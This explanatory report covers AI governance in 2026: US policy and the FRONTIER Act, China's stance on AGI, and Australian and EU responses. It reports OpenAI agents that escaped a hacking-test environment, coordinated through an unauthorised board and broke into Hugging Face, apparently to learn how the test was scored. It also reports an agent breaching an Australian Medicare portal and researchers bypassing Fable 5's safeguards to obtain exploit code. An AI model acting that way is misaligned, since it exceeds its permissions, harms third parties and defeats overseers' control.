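Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, divided the testimony into passages of one to six lines, and grouped these into themes. Three beliefs came up frequently among industry witnesses, and senators repeated them:

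- AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer and deal with climate change, but added that OpenAI's current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed the same benefits without that caution.
- AI is inevitable. Nvidia's chief scientist and Senator Cory Booker both said that the genie could not go back into the bottle.
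- American companies are doing the nation's work. Leach calls this "AI nationalism", the belief that these companies' technology promotes the country's culture, values and interests. On this view light regulation is the American way and strict regulation is foreign. The head of one AI company warned against copying China's "state-driven approach", and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy against the Chinese system.

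The study has limits. Leach gives examples of each belief without counting them, and openly criticizes the industry. The senators may also have held these views before any company testified, so the hearings can't show that the industry persuaded them.

A politician can expect very powerful AI and still not try to slow it down. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away", but he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He, Booker and Coons are all Democrats, so AI nationalism in Washington did not begin with the second Trump administration.

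### The push against regulation

The Trump administration at first clearly preferred fewer rules. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it promised to remove obstacles to innovation and speed up permits for data centres, according to Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan*. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against what he saw as a "patchwork" of state AI laws, as the law firm Baker Botts explains.

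Pam Bondi, then attorney general, followed up on 9 January 2026 with a memo, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which created a unit to challenge such laws in court. The unit would argue, among other things, that states were unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. In February the White House wrote to Utah legislators to oppose a Republican's bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans.

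An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration also needed Congress. In March, the administration published a framework for legislation in which it asked Congress to protect children and stop electricity costs from surging, according to AP. It also asked Congress to pass a federal law that overrides state laws, known as preemption, and not to create a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

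Up to this point, the administration's statements, its new legal unit and its proposed law were all meant to give AI companies fewer rules to follow.

### June: a voluntary system and a compulsory order

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was the first sign of a change. It gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, the job of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

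The order also included some of the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It set up a clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools. But it stated that its provisions on frontier models could not be used to require licences for new models.

That month the president also signed a memorandum to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The administration set firm conditions for the AI it was buying for itself. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reports.

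On 12 June, ten days after ruling out licences, the government in effect imposed one by ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had released these two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everybody.

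A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department was using export law, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export.

Officials were alarmed because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers used it to make the model identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again on 26 June, according to Fortune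 (2026), and lifted the remaining restrictions four days later.

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing down the threat. Still, the episode shows that the US government is able and willing to take a leading commercial model off the market within hours. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said afterwards that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the result an "ad hoc regulatory environment" and notes that OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers at the government's request.

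The order also shows that officials acted because they feared foreigners would get hold of an American model's hacking abilities. The letter that ended the restrictions, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, dealt with licences for exporting the models. A government that wanted only to keep American AI ahead of its rivals could have done all of this.

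### July: the Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its incident report.

After investigating, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. No foreign government or criminal had directed them, so keeping the model away from foreigners would not have prevented the break-in.

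The attack almost immediately gave some members of Congress a better argument for a bill they had already planned. On 23 July a group of Republicans and Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would regulate the most advanced models. They had published a first draft in June. One of the sponsors, the Republican Erin Houchin, pointed out that an AI system had been found that week to have escaped "its own developer's testing environment", according to a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

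Other bills deal with this kind of attack more directly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two that would make the operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, one of them from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy. A third would have a federal agency write security standards for organisations that use agents.

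President Trump repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for the concern about rogue agents, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. His administration did not announce a compulsory order against OpenAI like the one it had sent Anthropic, although OpenAI's agents had actually broken into another company. Officials may have lacked a suitable law. The June order told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which helps little when no person intended the break-in.

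### September to December: an accord and two task forces

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On one page, it describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls: the company monitors its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats.
2. An internal team: staff make sure that the controls work and fix any problems.
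3. An outside auditor: the company hires someone independent to check.
4. A board committee: independent directors review whether the company is complying.

In the accord, the companies also promised to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording fits what happened at Hugging Face, so the incident seems to have influenced the White House even though the president dismissed the concern. But the accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On the same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed.

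The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Its leaders come from intelligence, defence research, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump gave no indication of its powers when he announced it, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, and at that point nothing gave it a role in enforcing the accord.

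At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulating AI, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement.

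The third study matters because it puts the control of AI systems on the official agenda of an administration whose president calls the danger a hoax. Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, has also said it will consider what Congress could do. He compared AI to finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the industry. But those regulators can also punish a bank that ignores them, and nobody has given the Force a similar power.

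The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, is meant to coordinate cases in which foreign states, criminal organisations or fraudsters misuse AI. Prosecutors may have to notify it before they open an investigation or bring charges.

The Justice Department's new task force has also taken over the staff and cases of the unit that Bondi created in January to challenge state AI laws, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its tasks include advising on legislation that supports innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force therefore continues the administration's older policy and adds protection against criminals and spies.

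Members of the Force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held the first meeting of its board committee.

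The dates make the accord more serious than it looked in September, because anyone can now see whether a company is late. But they leave open how good the controls must be and whether the public will learn what the auditors find. The White House's account of the meeting mentions no penalty.

### The contest over binding rules

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of the accord into law. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The text published by Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could still train models above that threshold under supervision, while MIRI's draft treaty would ban training altogether at one-hundredth of that threshold.

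The largest developers would have to hire a government-licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, including its development and its use inside the company. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, the bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in one incident.

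| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Six companies that agreed to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for the largest |
| Who checks | An auditor chosen by the company | A verifier hired by the company and licensed by the government |
| Can officials stop a model? | No | Yes, if it poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
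| Penalty for refusing | None | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and prison for wilful violations |
| Effect on state laws | None | Overrides some of them |

The bill would cover internal use, so it could have applied to something like the Hugging Face attack. Officials might not have acted, though, because the agents killed nobody and a secretary would have had to judge that far worse harm was imminent.

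Several companies might prefer such a law to the way the Commerce Department treated Anthropic. When Anthropic complied with the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would at least know in advance what kind of danger justifies an emergency order.

The hardest dispute is over state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed its own law on frontier developers. Such a law can affect the whole country because a company is unlikely to build a separate model for each state.

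The June draft of the federal bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call. DLA Piper's *US Federal* found that it could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers while leaving most other AI laws in place. According to BillTrack50, the July version would still override state requirements for transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but preserve state powers over consumer protection and children's safety.

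Trahan has since been rewriting it. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). For example, if federal law gave companies three days to report an incident, a state could require a report within one day but could not allow a week. The July version would have stopped the state from setting its own deadline.

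Trahan would also add audits and disclosure rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to these changes. Many Republicans want a federal law mainly to set a single national standard, which Trahan's version would give up.

### What the midterms changed

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. They will hold at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, which should make more state laws possible.

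In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The subject hardly featured in earlier elections, but the poll question combined two issues. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills or a building site near their home. People who oppose data centres for those reasons do not necessarily want the federal government to audit frontier models.

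The Democrats' new majorities are too small to pass most laws without Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats must find at least four Republicans there. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

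Some Republicans might join them. Members of both parties have founded a House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to investigate AI incidents as they happen. Republicans and Democrats are also cooperating on tighter chip rules in the annual defence bill.

Democrats, however, have not yet agreed on what to do about AI. Their proposals range from audits and incident reports to kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, would not rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take work away from them. With a divided government and so many rival bills, the new Congress seems more likely to hold hearings early in 2027 than to pass a law on frontier AI quickly.

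### Security first, or mostly symbolic?

One interpretation of 2026 is that security concerns are overtaking the administration's wish not to regulate. In January, its main new AI body existed to fight states' AI rules. By December, the administration had pulled a leading model off the market, persuaded OpenAI to limit another, set up secret tests at the NSA, asked its science advisers to study the control of models, and got six companies to accept deadlines. Even a government that is reluctant to regulate can build up a regulatory system by responding to successive emergencies.

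On the other interpretation, the response remains mostly symbolic. The June order ruled out licences, and the accord has no penalties. The Force can recommend rules but not make them. Trump still rejects regulation, and the Justice Department still has the staff and cases it gathered to fight state laws. On this view, the new names and task forces mainly let the White House appear to act while it resists binding rules from Congress and the states.

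Both interpretations treat "security" as a single concern, but the record looks more consistent if foreign misuse is considered separately from misbehavior by the AI itself. The administration used compulsory powers to address the danger of foreigners misusing American AI, accepting serious disruption to an American company, but asked for promises when American AI misbehaved on its own. This suggests that officials have changed their minds about how dangerous the models are in the wrong hands, but have not yet accepted that they may be dangerous in American hands too. If so, officials are close to accepting the case for staying ahead of rivals but still far from accepting the case for agreed limits.

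It is also possible that officials do fear a loss of control and simply lack the legal powers to act on it, since export law was available in June and nothing similar was in July. Several events should help to show which explanation is right:

- The accord's deadlines: if a company misses one and officials do nothing, the accord is largely symbolic. If auditors report serious problems and a company delays a model at the government's insistence, it is working as regulation.
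- New York's law: a Justice Department lawsuit to block the RAISE Act after 1 January would show that the old policy is still strong.
- The Force's report: a request for legal power to stop dangerous models, whoever is using them, would be a real change. A recommendation of further voluntary standards would not.
- A bill on Trump's desk: his signature on something like the FRONTIER Act would be much better evidence than any speech, especially if it let officials halt a model inside the company that built it.
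- The next break-in by AI agents: a compulsory halt, with no foreigner or criminal involved, would show that the administration had come to see loss of control as a security problem.

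## What China's leaders believe and have done

The case for staying ahead of China is stronger if its government is also trying to build AGI than if it mainly wants more AI in factories and hospitals. Specialists have read the same Chinese documents and reached opposite conclusions. They disagree partly because China's leaders decide policy in private, and partly because one term is ambiguous.

### A term with two meanings

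The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", as in a spare part that fits many machines. The phrase can therefore mean AGI, or just AI that handles many kinds of task, unlike a system that only recognises faces.

In spring 2023 the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party, stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence", in the usual translation. China's top leaders had not used the term before, according to ChinaTalk. If they meant AGI, they had adopted the goal of matching human intelligence. But the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, in which case they were probably reacting to ChatGPT, then a few months old, and wanted Chinese companies to build something similar.

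A couple of months later the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, published an explanation. In *Does China care about AGI?*, from his newsletter High Capacity, Chan (2026) quotes its contrast between "specialized AI", which does one job, and "general AI", which can take on new ones. Chan thinks this supports the modest translation. The article is less clear, because its author also calls general AI "strong AI" and says it can generalise as people do. But the article's example is a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it knows to an unfamiliar task, and today's chatbots do much of that. An official could have wanted "general AI" in this sense without expecting it to change the balance of power.

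### What the plans contain

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, makes the fullest case that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. He starts with the 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan, which lists "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" among its research topics. Johnson thinks this made general intelligence a core research target. Chan points out that the phrase appears once, in passing.

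The two sides differ even more over AI Plus, the plan China's cabinet issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy. Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, said at Davos in January 2026 that "you cannot find any words talking about AGI" in the plan, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He said the government understood the importance of AGI but put more weight on adoption. Johnson reads AI Plus as a plan for AGI because it promotes AI agents and scientific models and predicts a "revolutionary leap in productive forces". This is the weakest part of his case, because a government that only wanted factories and laboratories to use current AI could have written the same things.

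China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, uses a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Two specialists translate it differently in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short commentaries. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes that the government wants to "explore" the development of AGI. The writer Johanna Costigan translates the passage as "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". She also notes that the government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI, and concludes that officials see it as worth researching but not urgent enough for a one-year plan.

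| Document | Use of the ambiguous term | Main emphasis on AI |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | Once, for a research topic | Making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 |
| Politburo statement, 2023 | Yes, calling for its "development" | An "innovation ecosystem" |
| AI Plus plan, 2025 | None | Adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
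| Government work report, 2026 | None | AI Plus and open-source models |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026–2030 | Yes, calling for "exploration" | AI across industry, home-grown chips and shared computing power |

The table is evidence against AGI being the state's main goal, but it is consistent with intense competition over AI in general. Martin Chorzempa, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, counts 52 mentions of AI in the new five-year plan, up from six in the previous one, and quotes military phrases such as "storm heavily fortified positions". Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, in Johnson's translation. Johnson takes this as tacit approval of AGI as an attainable goal, although Xi did not mention AGI.

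### State laboratories and company ambitions

Johnson's evidence from institutions is stronger. The city of Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020 to build agents with the main human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city issued measures to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province had its own three-year plan and offered subsidies to winning projects. Chan replies that local policies often use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably, which seems plausible for a provincial competition but hardly for BIGAI.

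Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) report in *Wuhan's AI Development* that researchers linked to BIGAI and Peking University are building a "social simulator" with state support. It is a virtual society in which software agents imitate the behaviour of millions of people. Officials would use it to test policies and watch for trouble, and the AI would learn by interacting with a realistic world instead of only reading text. The developers believe this will lead to AGI, which Hannas and colleagues, who work at a Georgetown University research centre, call a "national goal".

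This work used little computing power by the standards of frontier AI. Wuhan's AI Computing Center, which hosts another state-backed group's main model, had 400 petaflops in September 2024, about as much as 400 H100 chips if both figures use the same precision. At full capacity, it would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for a frontier model in the FRONTIER Act. Hannas and colleagues think China may have found a route to AGI that needs less computing power, through better algorithms or AI that learns from its surroundings. That is possible, and DeepSeek surprised people by doing more with less computing power, but a simulator built to help run a city is far from a proven path to AGI.

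Company leaders are much blunter than officials. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, went further in 2025 and predicted a superintelligence that would repeatedly improve itself. These statements are weak evidence of what the state wants, just as Sam Altman's ambitions are weak evidence of what the White House wants. Chinese developers may also mean something more modest by AGI than the term suggests. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that they generally use it to mean AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several.

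### Why Beijing might not be racing

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from spending. In early 2025, Alibaba announced about $52 billion of investment in cloud and AI hardware over three years, roughly $17.5 billion a year. Amazon spent nearly $78 billion in 2024, according to ChinaTalk. When China's industry ministry included "AGI" in a funding round, the projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips, and the ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse. These figures are old, and Chinese spending may have grown a lot since.

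Low spending could also mean that Chinese companies couldn't buy enough chips. ChinaTalk responds that China added an estimated one million or more AI chips in 2024, but scattered them across many small clusters and left many of those clusters underused. A government that expected AGI within a few years would have had a strong reason to concentrate the chips. It might also have let companies import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as they could get, but Chan observes that Beijing limited imports to leave room for Chinese chipmakers.

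The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* attributes the contrast to Beijing's preference for long-term development over Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Chan explains it more specifically, saying that many people in Chinese AI expect to catch up even if Americans reach AGI first. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, argues that Chinese teams can quickly copy a method once someone has shown that it works, as Chinese companies did with electric cars. People who believe this doubt that being first would bring a decisive strategic advantage, and they can let American companies pay for the expensive mistakes.

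This is probably the most important difference between the two governments, and it could disappear quickly. A Chinese government relying on its ability to catch up might change its mind if an American model did serious damage that China could not respond to.

### What China regulates, and why

A company must register its model with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. Baidu showed a version of its ERNIE bot in March 2023 but waited months for the regulator to finish its rules and grant a licence, according to ChinaTalk. Companies must also label AI-generated content, and since July 2026 separate rules have covered services that interact with people in a human-like way.

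China's regulators have therefore been willing to delay products, which a government in an all-out race would be reluctant to do. But people close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, so that chatbots avoid politically sensitive subjects. He found little attention to chemical or biological misuse. Loss of control over AI is not the regulators' main fear, and it was largely absent from companies' priorities, although some safety institutes were taking more interest in it. A check on public products would also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a developer's own test.

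Angela Zhang, a law professor, writes in the DigiChina collection that the five-year plan contains two approaches to new technology. Under "trigger-based regulation", officials let companies go ahead, then step in quickly once a concrete risk appears. Under "sandbox regulation", officials first create limited areas where companies can experiment. Robotaxis developed in this second way and now run in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States. Waiting for a trigger works well if the first accidents are small, but it would work poorly for an AI system whose first serious failure was a catastrophe.

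Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries needed laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure that "AI is always under human control" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). Triolo reports that one leading safety researcher joked that the remarks "could have been written by me". In the same passage, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American restrictions.

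Some Chinese scholars are more explicit. In CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University puts loss of control first in a list of risks from frontier AI and calls for China and the United States to cooperate on crisis communication. But Graylin thinks Chinese regulators are unlikely to accept proposals about loss of control and would be more receptive to proposals about stopping criminals and terrorists. For now, Xi's warning seems to have had more influence on scholars and diplomats than on the officials who approve models.

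Xi did not include the warning in his remarks at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he called AI an engine of growth and urged "the broad application of AI", without mentioning AGI or any danger from AI. The day before, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026), he had promoted China to business leaders as a huge testing ground for robots, self-driving vehicles and drone deliveries.

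This omission may not mean much, since both audiences had come to talk about trade. But at the same annual summit a year earlier, Xi (2025) had said in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at Session II* that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair". If he had come to see the control of AI as urgent in 2026, he did not say so to the region's leaders.

### Open models as diplomacy

In Shanghai, Xi also said that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, set up AI cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. The training is modest, at about 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world.

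The larger attraction is the models. Chinese companies release many of their best models as open-weight, so a university in Indonesia can download one and adapt it without paying an American company. Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". China has also created the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Indonesia and Brazil, but no major Western democracy. Graylin thinks Beijing set it up to compete with Western influence, even though its programme of training and shared computing closely resembles what the United Nations wants to do.

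Companies have their own reasons to release their models openly. Charles Sun of Yale argues in the DigiChina collection that a developer short of computing power can reasonably give its models away and compete on efficiency. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin much the same and said nobody in government had pressed them to close their models.

Chinese companies' open release of their models is good evidence against a state-led race, whatever their motive. American companies and intelligence agencies can download the models, so a government hoping for a decisive lead would be giving part of it away. But this evidence depends on companies continuing to release their best models.

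### What changed in 2026

By July, Chinese officials were discussing whether to stop some of those releases. The commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to talk about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* adds that officials suggested making leaks of proprietary AI an offence under national security law.

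American models were part of the reason. In June the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chinese officials feared that the United States could use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software, according to two people quoted by Outlook India. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, argued that China should build its own equivalent.

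Chinese success was another reason. Later in July the start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, according to World Journal's *「Kimi時刻」重估中國實力*. Herald Business' *China eyes tighter AI and chip export controls after 'Kimi shock'*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the commerce ministry was then considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of Chinese models, and whether to restrict companies from sending core data abroad to train models. The ministry also wanted to make it harder for foreigners to buy promising Chinese AI companies.

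Nothing was settled when those reports appeared, and some companies had objected that strict limits would drive away foreign customers. Graylin could not tell why laboratory leaders had reported no pressure to close their models. The leaders might not have known about the plans, officials might have disagreed among themselves, or the limits might have been narrower than the reports suggested.

In February, Chan had said that a shift towards closed models would be a sign that Beijing had started to race, so the discussions are evidence against his conclusion. The evidence is weak, because a government that saw AI as a valuable export industry would also want to prevent theft and foreign takeovers. Under the proposal that World Journal describes, foreigners could still pay to use Chinese models over the internet, and a state trying to hide a decisive capability would not sell access to it.

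### How sure an outsider can be

Outsiders can be fairly confident about China's published priorities, because the plans, budgets and company behaviour mostly agree. They know much less about what Xi privately expects AI to become. A small classified programme could also exist without leaving a trace in these sources.

A large secret AGI programme would be harder to hide than a small one. According to Graylin, Chinese developers still train their frontier models mostly on foreign chips in data centres abroad, and a government would be unlikely to put a secret national project there. The evidence through mid-2026 makes a state-led crash programme for AGI unlikely, but it is a weaker guide to how Beijing would react to another model like Mythos.

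| Sign | What was visible in 2026 | What would suggest a state-led race |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled compute | A national network that sends work to underused data centres, and plans to explore very large clusters | The state takes over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent, or gives one developer a giant cluster |
| Secrecy | Discussions about blocking foreign downloads | Leading developers stop releasing weights and papers, and their researchers stop attending conferences |
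| Military control | A Wuhan supercomputing centre that does some defence work | Officers direct a leading laboratory's research or decide who may use its models |

State ownership is a less useful sign. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, but central and local governments want shares in many start-ups, often for jobs and tax revenue. Pooling compute could also have an ordinary purpose. Kendra Schaefer, a consultant who contributed to the DigiChina collection, says the national computing network is a way to get more work out of scarce chips, since Chinese organisations use shared cloud services much less than American ones do. The network would be a stronger sign if most of its capacity went to one laboratory, especially if that laboratory had just stopped publishing.

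## What other governments want and can affect

Most governments will use frontier AI without building it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but can influence developers through its market, its regional standing or its rules.

These governments want economic growth and reliable access to the best models, but they fear becoming dependent on other countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that relying on AI controlled by American or Chinese companies would expose a country's economy and politics to decisions made elsewhere. This happened in June, when an American order led Anthropic to shut off two models for every customer worldwide. A foreign company's agents can also do damage in a country that has no say over how the company runs them, as happened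 in Australia.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian health data broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and opened private files of general data. OpenAI's own review found that the agent had not reached patient records, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

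Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor, but the delay was harder to excuse. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI did not notice the breach until August and told the government only in September, through a low-level public email inbox. The deputy prime minister had met Sam Altman a week before the email.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Australia to answer questions from a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

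Australian police did not investigate, because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wants to change the law, and said nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was loaded.

The inquiry, which includes members of both main parties, called on the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also called for companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). That condition would not have covered the Medicare agent unless OpenAI had trained it in Australia.

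On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review, whose findings he did not publish. The government plans a regulator that can test models and penalise companies, and it will consider a new crime of failing to prevent AI from doing serious harm. It expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

The recommendation asks the Australian government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This is more cautious than news reports, which said that Australia would make companies report AI incidents. A deadline that started when a company discovered a breach would have brought news of the OpenAI Medicare breach forward from September to August. It would not have helped between June and August, when OpenAI didn't know about the breach.

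### The European Union's powers over models

The European Union already has a law of the kind Australia is planning. Its AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in America's proposed FRONTIER Act. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, says they must also use outside experts to test very capable models and monitor them after release, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

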